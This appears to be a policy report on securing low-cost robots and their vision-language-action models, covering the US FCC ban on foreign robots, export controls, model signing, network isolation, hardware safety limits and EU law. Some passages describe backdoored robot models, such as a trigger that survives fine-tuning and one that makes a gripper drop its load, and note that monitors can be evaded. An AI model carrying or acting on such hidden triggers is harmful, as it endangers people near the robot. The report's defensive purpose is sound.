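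Programmers wrote ArduPilot's rules for keeping an aircraft stable and following a route, so it is not a VLA model. The operation is good evidence that openly available control software can have serious military uses without any change to its basic purpose, but much weaker evidence that a lone attacker could do the same. Ukraine's security service planned the operation for 18 months, according to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025), and had to get small drones close to bases as far away as Irkutsk, almost 2,500 miles from Ukraine.

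| | Cheap tabletop arm | Robot dog | Small drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented load | A Lego brick, in Bühler and Schutera's test | A machine gun, in the video that Michigan Tech describes | Munitions, in the attack that Janes analysed |
| Speed | Slow; the test allowed 30 seconds per brick | Roughly that of a person on foot | Much faster than a person on foot |
| Reach | The table it is fixed to | Places it can walk to, including indoors | Over fences and walls, within its flying range |
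| Autonomy | Can perform a demonstrated task unattended | Usually steered by a person or a purpose-built program | Can follow a route on autopilot; a person often flies the final approach |
| Reliability | About 50% in the Lego test | The videos give no measure | Hit four of five targeted bases, though the success rate of each drone is unclear |

The arm is the only machine in the table with a documented use of a small VLA model, and it is the least capable of hurting anyone. The risk would increase if a model could reliably guide a robot dog through an unfamiliar building, because an attacker would no longer need a radio link or a skilled operator.

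### Pledges, licences and law

The videos of armed robots led Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree to publish a joint pledge in October 2022. According to Fortune (2022), they promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support others who do. They were particularly worried about machines that are widely available and can reach places where people live and work.

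The pledge covers the companies' own conduct and support, but it can't stop a customer from attaching a weapon after the sale. Other makers never signed it. Unitree signed, and its robot dogs have taken part in drills with Chinese soldiers, but that alone doesn't prove that Unitree armed the robots or helped anyone else to. Robotics & Automation News (2022) reported that the signatories also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, which suggests that they didn't expect a voluntary promise to be enough.

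A maker's terms of sale can go further if the company can enforce them. The company can refuse repairs or close the account of a customer who arms a robot. It might also disable the robot remotely, but that requires the kind of access that Doshi fears Beijing could exploit. The bare SO-101 has no account or cloud service to cut off, which protects its owner's privacy but also means nobody can stop its misuse remotely.

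The SO-101's Apache 2.0 licence places no limits on what people use the arm for. A more restrictive licence would mainly affect companies and universities, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. It would be unlikely to deter someone planning an assault.

With a gated download, the publisher approves each user before releasing the file. This creates a record and may deter casual misuse, but an approved user can pass the file to anyone. Gating also makes it harder for outsiders to inspect the model, and allowing such inspection was one of the main reasons to publish it.

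Laws against assault, property damage and illegal weapons still apply when the offender uses a robot, even if a filter misses the intent or the model's safeguards have been removed. But these laws mostly take effect after the harm, and an unattended robot may make it harder to identify the person responsible. Separate limits on speed and force could prevent some injuries, but an owner who controls the hardware could remove those too.

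### Whether open release widens misuse

The case against open release is that it gives dangerous abilities to more people and leaves nobody able to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users can fine-tune open-weight models for harmful purposes and remove their safeguards without oversight. It adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, so the main concern is highly motivated attackers.

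*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models misses much of the problem, because fine-tuning can also weaken closed models whose providers allow it. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe. But the provider of a closed model can refuse to let a suspicious customer fine-tune it, keep records or close an account, none of which is possible once an open model has been downloaded. How useful that oversight is for robots depends on whether the provider can recognise misuse, and Karne and Balaji's results suggest that it often couldn't.

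Most robot models also have few safeguards for anyone to remove. For cheap robots, the stronger reply is that hardware and existing control software matter more than the model. A person can already steer an armed robot dog by hand, and ArduPilot was available long before SmolVLA. Withholding SmolVLA would deprive hobbyists and researchers of a useful tool and barely hinder a malicious owner. It would be easier to justify withholding a model that could reliably run a mobile robot in unfamiliar places, and its publisher would have to make that decision before release.

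## Whether banning foreign-made robots reduces the risk

The American ban on new foreign-made robots mainly reduces the danger that a foreign government could order a manufacturer to misuse the robots it sells. The ban keeps future Chinese robot dogs and humanoids, and their update services, off the open market. But Chinese robots approved before the ban are still on sale, and an American owner can still run a control model downloaded from China.

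### What counts as a foreign-produced robot

The FCC (2026) announced the ban on July 28 in a notice numbered DA 26-786, which adopts the security agencies' definition of an "advanced robotic device". According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a covered robot is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It works at a distance from its operator, following commands or responding to its sensors.
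- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

The definition includes humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots. It also includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the conditions, as the FCC confirmed in guidance that K&L Gates describes. It excludes drones, cars and medical devices. A maker can't avoid the rule by shipping a robot with its Wi-Fi turned off, because the definition depends on what the parts can do.

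A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and its domestic share must exceed 65%:

domestic share = cost of domestic components / cost of all components

Sidley, citing the regulation, says the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, although K&L Gates gives 70%. An American company that assembles a robot dog in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts can currently spend just under $3,500 on foreign parts. At a 75% threshold, it would have to spend less than $2,500 from 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. But a part's cost is a poor guide to the security risk it poses. A foreign radio board costing $100 would make up only 1% of the total, even if every command from the internet passed through it.

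### Arms, parts and model weights

The rule almost certainly doesn't cover an SO-101 clamped to a table, because a clamped arm isn't a mobile device. This holds even if the rule's exclusion for fixed robots, which mentions "industrial or medical use", may not apply to a hobbyist's arm. Mounting the same arm on a wheeled base could bring it under the rule. Policy Gradients reads the definition as including arms with mobile bases.

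The listing doesn't cover motors and batteries sold separately. A different FCC rule, in force since October 13, bars new products that contain certain "logic-bearing components", such as chips, from companies named on the Covered List. It applies only if the component's maker would itself have been refused authorisation for the finished product. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that the rule doesn't cover parts from a company just because that company makes foreign robots. The list published with the July notice did not name Unitree.

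The chip rule also shows how hard it can be to trace a part's origin. The FCC first enforced it against a dashboard camera and a video transmitter with chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. Huawei had not included HiSilicon in the list of relevant subsidiaries it filed with the FCC in 2023.

Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* notes that the definition includes model weights, but only as one kind of software that can control a covered robot. Coverage depends on the hardware. A model file emits no radio signals and needs no FCC authorisation, so the rule does not restrict downloading one from abroad. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has proposed making manufacturers disclose the hardware and software in their products. These disclosures might identify the model a robot came with, but not one its owner installed later.

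Sidley compares the robot listing with a Commerce Department rule on connected cars, which targets products linked to China or Russia and restricts their software starting with the 2027 model year. A similar rule for robots would come closer to addressing Fenkell's worry about Chinese training data, but officials would still have to decide whether an American model trained on Chinese recordings counted as Chinese.

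### Exemptions and updates

A maker of a new foreign robot can apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for a Conditional Approval by January 1, 2028, and must include a plan to move production to the United States. The first two approvals, in September, went to the Swedish mower company Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse-robot company ANSCER. These approvals have no expiry date but depend on the companies keeping to their plans and on further vetting, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*.

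Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reported that five more robot makers had received exemptions by late October. Four are American and one is South Korean. The American companies presumably needed exemptions because they manufacture abroad or use too many foreign parts. None of the seven companies exempted by then is Chinese. Dreid's *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (2026) reported that the FCC announced further exemptions in November, some of them for robots.

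Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that by November 25 the government had approved 71 companies across drones, routers, power inverters and robots, and that the average review had fallen from 40 days to 24. A review that short is unlikely to include a thorough search for hidden access. Laflamme took about three months to find two ways into the G1, and some approvals cover whole families of robots.

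Shops can still import and sell any model that the FCC authorised before July 28, but manufacturers can't change the hardware without a waiver. On October 22, Intel received the first such waiver for robots, which allows it to modify automated vehicles in its own factories for one year.

Without a waiver, the listing would also have blocked security patches. Since December 2025, FCC rules have prevented manufacturers from making even minor changes to authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that restriction for software and firmware updates that protect consumers or keep the robots working. The waiver lasts until at least January 1, 2029. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026) reports that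 the FCC's earlier listings of drones and routers blocked updates at first, and that the agency then issued temporary waivers and later extended them.

### Four robots under the rule

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a new humanoid in December 2026. Without a Conditional Approval, it can't sell the robot to American companies or households. A laboratory might get one through an allowance for research imports, but the FCC has proposed cutting that allowance from 4,000 units to 40. This rule doesn't stop federal agencies from buying the robot either, because the FCC states that the listing doesn't affect government purchases. For everyone else, the ban removes the risk that this robot's maker would misuse its access. How much safer those buyers are overall depends on what they buy instead, which could be an older Chinese humanoid.

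If the FCC authorised the humanoid before July 28, the ban changes little. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree told prospective investors its main existing products remain authorised but future models might not reach the American market. Ma writes for the Chinese state-run Global Times, but a company preparing to sell shares had good reason to disclose that risk. Unitree's cloud service and updates can still reach these robots. Minor software changes generally require no filing with the FCC, so the agency might not know that Unitree had sent an update or what it contained.

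A robot built in Ohio can run a Chinese open-weight model without breaking the rule. Even if officials counted the model as a component, it would add nothing to the cost of foreign parts because it is free to download. If the publisher had planted a trigger like INFUSE's, which survived clean fine-tuning in tests, the robot's American frame and motors would not protect against it. The exemption process covers the origin of a robot's onboard software, but a robot that qualifies as a domestic end product never goes through it.

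A foreign-built arm running an American model is also outside the rule if the arm is fixed in place. The same arm on a wheeled base that meets the other conditions would need an exemption, even if the model is trustworthy. The model's origin doesn't affect whether the rule applies in either case. A hobbyist can therefore import a fixed arm with foreign motor firmware, run a foreign model on it, and connect it to an exposed LeRobot server without any contact with the FCC.

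### Drones, the Pentagon's list and Congress

The closest precedent is the listing of foreign-made drones in December 2025. FCC (2025) quotes the determination behind the listing, which states that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States". Officials later exempted toy drones and added temporary exceptions for drones that are on a Pentagon-approved list or meet the domestic-content test.

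The law firm Pillsbury reports that the FCC has proposed stopping the import and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had previously approved. Akin's *Foreign-Produced Power Inverters And Advanced Robotic Devices Added To FCC's Covered List* warns that the FCC could do the same to authorised robots. That would reduce future sales of those models but would not remove the robots already in laboratories and warehouses.

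Other measures concern what the government itself buys and uses. The Pentagon has added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which mainly affects the department's own contracts. A House bill would restrict the military's use of Chinese robots. A proposal backed by Senator Tom Cotton would go further. According to the radio station WFMD, it would stop all federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies tied to foreign adversaries. It would also cover robots used by contractors or paid for with federal grants. The ban on operating the robots would begin a year after enactment.

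| Measure | What brings a robot or drone under it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Drone listing, December 2025 | Foreign production of the drone or of a listed component | FCC authorisation of new models |
| Robot listing, July 2026 | Foreign manufacture, or too many foreign parts by cost | FCC authorisation of new models |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | The maker's links to China's armed forces | Mainly Pentagon contracts |
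| House bill on military use | Chinese manufacture | Use by the armed forces |
| Cotton's bill | The maker's ties to a foreign adversary | Purchase and use by federal agencies, including through contractors and grants |

The purchasing measures fit the argument about spying better than the FCC listing does. They concentrate on government work, where a hostile state has the most to gain from a robot's camera, and they apply according to who controls the manufacturer. They also cover robots that the FCC listing does not affect. Under Cotton's bill, for example, an agency would have to stop using models that the FCC had already approved. The measures would not protect a private power station or a university laboratory working without federal money.

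### How well the ban serves the case for exclusion

Doshi's argument about compelled access concerns the people who run a company and its servers, whereas the FCC's listing depends on where a robot was built and what its parts cost. Most Chinese robot makers build in China, so the two criteria often give the same result, but not always. The listing would not cover robots that a Chinese-owned company assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts, even if engineers in China wrote the updates. Husqvarna needed an exemption even though it is not subject to China's intelligence law in Sweden. The Department of War can consider ownership when it reviews an application, but a company that passes the cost test doesn't have to apply.

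The manufacturer's control of updates is a stronger argument for the ban. Blocking a new model removes the risk of a hostile update before anyone depends on the robot. The FCC still allows updates to models already on sale, presumably because it considered unpatched robots the greater danger. That is reasonable given the published evidence, since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Unitree's robots that outsiders could exploit, but nobody has documented a hostile update from the company.

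China's share of the market also supports the argument about dependence, although the figures measure different things and some come from interested parties.

| Market | Chinese share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 | 90% | Liu's CNN report |
| Humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026 | 97% | The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), which gives no source for it |
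| Four-legged robots sold worldwide | Almost 70% | Chinese authorities, as reported in the Romanian article *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* (2026) |
| Robotics training data sold commercially | About 90% | Scale AI's internal estimate |

The increase from 90% to 97% doesn't show that the ban failed, because the two humanoid figures may come from different counts and the ban began two months before the later period ended. Both figures cover world shipments, so they don't measure how many American buyers would lack an alternative if China stopped selling. The Straits Times reports that factories have yet to use humanoids on a large scale and that Chinese makers have sold thousands to researchers and other robot companies. For now, a sudden cut-off would probably hurt research more than production.

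China has since given the agencies better evidence that such a cut-off could happen. On November 30, it announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need licences from December 29. According to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*, the rules cover legged robots that can reach 20 kilometres an hour, including Unitree's B2 robot dog, but exempt many humanoids. They also cover specialised software and technology for navigation, motion control and the training of AI models for legged robots. The Chinese export rules therefore cover some software that the American import rule leaves out. It is unclear how they would apply to a model that someone posts free online.

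A licence requirement is less severe than an embargo. The Straits Times describes the move as tit-for-tat, so the American ban may have helped to provoke the kind of restriction it was meant to guard against. The controls also cover certain integrated robot joints. An American robot can meet the domestic-content test with up to about a third of its parts, by cost, coming from China. Losing access to a joint that nobody else makes would stop production, even if the joint accounts for only 5% of the robot's cost. A list of hard-to-replace components would address this dependence more directly than a test based on share of cost.

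The remaining argument, from Malchano, is that a buyer can't prove a device hasn't been compromised. If so, refusing the device is a sensible precaution wherever a break-in would do great harm. But this reasoning applies even more strongly to models, which are harder to inspect than firmware, and the ban doesn't cover them.

### Where the objections hold

Flaws in American and European products, such as the TUG hospital robots, weaken the case for banning robots because they are foreign-made. A buyer who replaces a Unitree robot with an equally insecure American one has less reason to worry that Beijing will give the maker orders, but an attacker within Bluetooth range is as dangerous as before. The European Union's security requirements, which apply to all makers, address this second risk.

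The ban's largest gap is that it covers only new robot models. A company can legally sell more units of an old model each year, so the number of Chinese robots in American buildings could keep growing. The freeze on hardware changes could also leave those robots less secure. If the best fix for the shared keys behind UniPwn were a new chip to protect a separate key in each robot, the maker would need a waiver to add it to robots sold in the United States.

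Consumer Reports warns that owners might stop receiving updates after January 1, 2029, leaving their devices exposed, but notes that the government has extended such a deadline before, for routers. The FCC has also proposed making some of its temporary waivers permanent, according to Legal 500. If the FCC let the waiver for updates lapse, criminals would benefit more than Beijing, because a flaw that researchers published in 2029 would remain unpatched on every affected robot, while a maker acting under secret orders might ignore an American ban on updates anyway.

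The ban will probably also raise costs for laboratories that relied on cheap Chinese robots, though it is too early to say by how much. The proposed limit of 40 research imports could also harm security, because American researchers would have fewer new foreign models to examine and would know less about robots that other countries, including allies, still use.

The government's published results don't show whether the ban makes anyone safer. The FCC claims that the 71 approved companies have promised $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 American jobs. These promises cover all four product categories, and they would be the same if every new factory produced insecure robots. A test of security would compare, before and after the ban, how many robots in use have known, unpatched flaws and how quickly makers fix new ones.

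### What origin can predict

A robot maker's home country usually indicates which government can give it orders and which export controls could interrupt its supplies. In China's case, published laws and rules support both concerns, but there is still no documented case of such a government order involving a robot. Origin also helps a buyer judge who could tamper with an update, if the buyer checks who writes and signs the software as well as where the factory is.

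A robot's country of origin is a much weaker guide to ordinary security flaws. The LeRobot flaw came from a company based in the United States. Buyers have reason to worry about Unitree because of its record, but they can't generalize from it to Chinese engineering without equally close tests of other makers' robots.

For models, whether a ban reduces the risk depends on who could have planted the trigger. A government could order a publisher under its authority to alter a base model before release, so the publisher's country is relevant to that risk, although the FCC rule does not take it into account. The publisher's country matters little for poisoned demonstrations on a public site, because people anywhere can contribute to an American project such as SmolVLA's. It has no bearing on the risk from a malicious owner, who can give a harmful instruction to a sound model on a robot built entirely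 in the United States.

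## Protecting a robot whose model or firmware is not trusted

A robot owner who can't prove that a model or its firmware is clean can still limit the damage they could do. The usual method is to combine several partial defences, since a check that catches a swapped file won't stop a Bluetooth attack. Some of these defences cost almost nothing. But most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary computers, and published robot tests more often show how an attacker got past a defence than how well one worked.

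### Fixed versions, hashes and signatures

An owner can start by recording the exact version of every file the robot uses and installing only those versions. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files, so an owner can request a particular past revision of *smolvla_base*. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads an altered model, this owner doesn't receive it. But the owner doesn't receive fixes either, so someone who stays on LeRobot 0.5.1 keeps its model-server flaw, CVE-2026-25874.

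A cryptographic hash lets the owner check that a file is the recorded one. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing even one of SmolVLA's 450 million parameters produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash. The owner must get the correct hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can also replace the hash shown beside it.

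A digital signature deals with that problem by tying the hashes to a publisher. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Signing and checking a model work as follows:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
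2. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher holds.
3. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
4. The owner's software uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest, as the package description for *model-signing 1.1.1* explains.
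6. It checks that the signer is the publisher the owner expected.

If an attacker alters SmolVLA's weights but not the manifest, the hashes no longer match. If the attacker also rewrites the manifest, the old signature is no longer valid. But if the attacker signs the new manifest with a different key, the hash and signature checks both pass, and only checking the signer's identity reveals the swap. The owner therefore has to know whose signature to expect. For example, the openly labelled copy of SmolVLA under the name qualiaadmin could carry a valid signature from qualiaadmin.

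Publishers can sign a model with a bare key, a certificate they issued themselves or got from an outside authority, or a service called Sigstore, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Sigstore ties the signature to a login, so a small publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years. But someone who steals that login may be able to sign as the publisher.

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher signs the file after training, so the signature doesn't show that the training was clean. A publisher who planted a lasting trigger like INFUSE's could sign the result, and so could an honest one who had unknowingly trained on poisoned recordings.

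Signing the datasets as well doesn't close this gap, because a contributor could sign poisoned demonstrations. The OpenSSF format can cover datasets, and OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) describes extending it to them and to AI agents' workflows. If somebody later caught the contributor, the signature would help developers work out which of their models had used the recordings, provided they had a record of what went into each model. In 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the details that the format might include in future, but a list of sources would still be the publisher's own claim.

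There is no public record of a signature check stopping a sabotaged robot model, which is unsurprising because nobody has documented such a model outside research. The case for signing robot models rests on how well signatures already protect other software, and on how little effort it takes to check a signature with a free tool once the publisher has signed the model.

### Component lists and safe file formats

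A software bill of materials lists the programs inside a product and their versions. For an SO-101, a useful list would include LeRobot and its Python packages, the revision of SmolVLA, any datasets used in fine-tuning, and the motor firmware. When someone discloses a flaw, the owner can check within minutes whether the robot has the affected version. Owners of Unitree's B2 would also have learned from such a list that it shared a codebase with the Go2, so a flaw in one was likely to affect the other.

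The list can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported, and its completeness depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it. Unitree's documentation for the Go1 never mentioned the CloudSail remote-access program, and a maker that omits a program from the manual could omit it from the list too.

Choosing safetensors over pickle takes the owner almost no effort, but it protects only against malicious code in the weights file. An owner who needs an unfamiliar script can run it on a computer that holds no passwords and has no connection to the robot.

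### Separating the robot from other machines

The next group of measures limits which machines can communicate with the robot and which commands it will accept.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for the robot and its computer | A hijacked robot that searches the office network, or an infected laptop that reaches the robot | Attacks between devices on the robot's own network | A firewall and someone to maintain it |
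| Blocked outbound traffic | Telemetry, and tunnels like the Go1's | Data sent by Bluetooth or a mobile-phone connection | Cloud features and remote support |
| Offline operation | Takeover through the internet | Nearby radio attacks, and triggers in the model | Updates by hand, and no remote model server |
| Authenticated commands | Commands from strangers | Harmful commands from an authorised computer or a sabotaged model | Software that supports it, and keys to manage |
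| Signed updates | Firmware altered by anyone without the signing key | A harmful update that the maker itself signs | Little for the owner, who usually can't add it if the maker hasn't |

Blocking outbound traffic matters because a tunnel like CloudSail's starts from inside the building, and an ordinary router lets the robot open it.

Firewall records are also an inexpensive way to monitor a robot, because they show how much data it sends even when the data is encrypted. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined sent about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, which is 288 messages and 1.3 megabytes a day. A continuous video stream at one megabit per second would be 10.8 gigabytes a day, about 8,000 times as much. An owner could easily notice that difference, but not the extra data from an occasional still picture.

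Isolation has failed when it left one route open, such as the short-range radio in the GEEKCon test. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack could also bypass the owner's firewall by making a G1 join another Wi-Fi network. A laboratory that can't trust the firmware can't fully trust a "Bluetooth off" setting either, so it is safer to switch off the whole robot when nobody is using it.

To authenticate a command, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag:

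tag = f(secret key, message number, command)

The robot, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the tags differ. It accepts each message number only once, so an attacker who records a genuine "open gripper" command can't send it again later. The robot also has to check the tag before it interprets the rest of the message, because loading a pickle message, the kind LeRobot's server uses, can run an attacker's code.

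Each robot also needs its own key. With separate keys, someone who took one Unitree robot apart couldn't have used UniPwn on the others.

Signing updates is safer than protecting them with a shared secret, because the robot needs only the maker's public key, which an attacker can't use to make new updates. Exposed key material made Unitree's updates vulnerable in February 2026. A well-designed robot also refuses to install older versions, because an attacker could otherwise use a genuine, signed file to bring back a flaw that had been fixed.

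### Keeping an offline robot patched

Blocking a robot's access to its maker's servers also blocks security fixes from the maker. Anyone nearby who has the published exploit can still attack an offline Go2 with the UniPwn flaw. A connected Go2 may get a fix, but Unitree can also install anything else it chooses. For a school or a hobbyist, an attacker using a published flaw is probably the greater danger. A laboratory doing military research may have more to fear from the maker, and if so, buying a different robot would be safer than relying on a firewall.

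Many owners could compromise by keeping the robot offline and installing updates by hand. They would download the file on another computer, check its signature and try it on one robot first. They could also wait a few weeks to see whether other users report problems, but waiting leaves the robot with any flaws the update fixes. If attackers begin using a flaw ten days after the patch appears and the owner waits 30 days to install it, the robot is exposed for 20 days.

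Some robots fetch updates only through an app, so the owner has to connect them for a while. A robot connected for an hour a month is online 0.14% of the time, which gives opportunistic remote attackers little chance to reach it. Keeping the connection short doesn't protect against a malicious update, because the robot would install it during that hour.

Some flaws can be fixed without updating the robot. Unitree's cloud fix for one of the flaws Laflamme found protects even offline G1s, because the attacker needed the cloud service whether or not the robot was using it. The flaw in the robot's Bluetooth program still needs new firmware. American owners of foreign robots can't be sure how long they will receive updates, because the FCC's waiver allowing them is guaranteed only until January 1, 2029.

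### Limits that the model can't change

An independent safety controller limits the robot's movements whatever the model commands. It needs its own measurement of speed or position, its own means of cutting power to the motors, and settings that the model's computer can't rewrite. If the owner loses control of the robot, a limit that exists only in its main software, like the G1's collision detection, can be lost too. The safety controller also shouldn't rely on the robot's own reports, which an intruder can falsify, as the attack on ABB's controller showed.

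Limiting speed is especially effective because the energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed:

kinetic energy = ½ × effective moving mass × speed²

The effective moving mass is the part of the arm's weight, plus its load, that a person would feel in a collision. For 5 kg, the energies are:

at 2 m/s: ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 J

at 0.25 m/s: ½ × 5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.16 J

Cutting the speed to an eighth cuts the kinetic energy to a sixty-fourth, for example from 10 joules to 0.16 joules. A 1 kg bag of sugar has about 10 joules after falling a metre and 0.16 joules after falling 1.6 centimetres.

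A slow arm also stops sooner. Suppose the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the arm by 5 m/s every second. The distance travelled is:

stopping distance = speed × 0.1 + speed² / (2 × 5)

At 2 m/s the arm travels another 60 centimetres, more than enough to reach someone standing beside the table. At 0.25 m/s it travels about 3 centimetres. The lower speed also slows the work, since moving a metre takes four seconds instead of half a second.

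The controller needs to limit force as well as speed, because a slow arm can still pin a hand against a wall. A force limit that is safe for a padded gripper may not be safe for a blade. An arm pushing with 10 newtons exerts a pressure of 0.1 megapascals through a 1 cm² pad, but 10 megapascals through a 1 mm² knife tip. At 0.25 m/s, the arm that picked up a knife in *TMT*'s test could carry it half a metre in two seconds without breaking the speed limit. A position limit could keep the arm out of a particular area, but an ordinary safety controller can't distinguish a knife from a carrot.

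It can't prevent a badly timed release either. DropVLA's trigger opens the gripper, which is a normal command. A 1 kg bottle that falls one metre gains:

1 × 9.8 × 1 = 9.8 J

That is almost all the energy that the speed limit removed, and if the bottle contains acid, the energy hardly matters. Defences here have to change the robot's surroundings, for example by keeping knives out of reach and putting a tray under the arm. Monitors such as TMT and TrustVLA, by Fu and colleagues, might detect the trigger itself, but they run on the computer that an intruder may control.

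Cutting the power is also less safe on a humanoid, which may fall over. If a 41 kg robot's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules, 20 times the energy of the fast arm. A controlled crouch would be safer but depends on the firmware that the owner doesn't trust. An overhead tether or a fence doesn't depend on the firmware, but it takes away most of the robot's freedom to walk around.

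Physics and long use with industrial robots support independent limits, but researchers have not yet published a test of such limits against a backdoored VLA model.

### What European law requires of robot makers

The European Union has made many of these measures legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers connected hardware and software. The Machinery Regulation covers machines' physical safety, including hazards from a network connection. A factory robot will usually have to satisfy both.

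| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 11, 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties on product design, updates and component lists |
| August 2, 2028 | The latest date for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

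The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty is already in force. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its robot must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give them more detail within 72, and tell affected users. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty covers even products that the maker no longer supports. But a researcher's demonstration doesn't make a vulnerability "actively exploited", so the public evidence on UniPwn, which American officials classed as a proof of concept, would not have been enough to trigger the duty.

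The maker of a robot vulnerable to UniPwn would have found the Act's main duties harder to meet. From December 2027 makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must protect commands and programs from changes that the user hasn't authorised. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Robots aren't among the product categories that need stricter assessment under the Act, so their makers can generally judge their own compliance, which is a weak check on a dishonest maker.

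The Act also requires a component list, but the list need only cover top-level dependencies, and the maker decides whether to show it to customers. The Act addresses the patching conflict by making automatic security updates the default for consumer products and letting owners turn them off. It exempts products for industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations. Makers must also separate security fixes from new features where they can, so a cautious owner has less to examine before installing a patch.

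These duties apply to each individual robot when the maker first puts it on the market. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that designing a product before the deadline doesn't exempt it. A G1 newly supplied to the EU in 2028 would have to comply, whereas the American ban lets shops keep importing models that the FCC has already authorised. Robots that reached the EU market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

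The Act treats Chinese and European makers alike, but it allows for concerns about foreign control. Its introductory text says regulators should consider non-technical risks, such as a foreign law that gives the state arbitrary access to a company's data. It also lets member states restrict particular suppliers on such grounds. A European government could therefore require secure engineering from every maker and still exclude Unitree from a sensitive site.

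### How the rules treat free software

The publisher of free open-source software generally has no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act if it doesn't make money from the software. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project has no such duties either. Hosting free software on a public site doesn't by itself count as selling it.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, an organisation that provides long-term support for a free project intended for commercial use counts as an open-source steward. Its duties include a security policy, reporting, cooperation with the authorities and corrective action, according to the Linux Foundation's *How OSPOs Are Preparing Organizations for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act exempts stewards from fines.

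It is less clear whether Hugging Face is a manufacturer or a steward of LeRobot. Orrick says that free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to earn money from other services, though offering separate paid support isn't enough. LeRobot 0.6.0 can send training jobs to computers that users rent from Hugging Face, and regulators or a court would have to decide whether that makes Hugging Face a manufacturer. The Act's definition of open-source software also depends on shared source code, which fits LeRobot better than a file of weights.

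A company that sells a robot with SmolVLA built in can't pass its responsibility back to the volunteers. It must take care that the components don't weaken the robot's security, and must report and fix any vulnerabilities it finds in them. The Act suggests checking a component's update history, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra security tests. Those checks suit LeRobot's code, but none is likely to find a hidden trigger in SmolVLA.

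### The Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, doesn't create a hazard. It also sets requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation doesn't make clear how that phrase applies to a model like SmolVLA, whose parameters stay fixed while the robot works but change when the owner fine-tunes it.

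Many documents give the wrong starting date for the new EU machinery regulation. An official correction moved it from January 14 to January 20, 2027, according to a table by the compliance firm IBF Solutions. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) still gave the earlier date in October.

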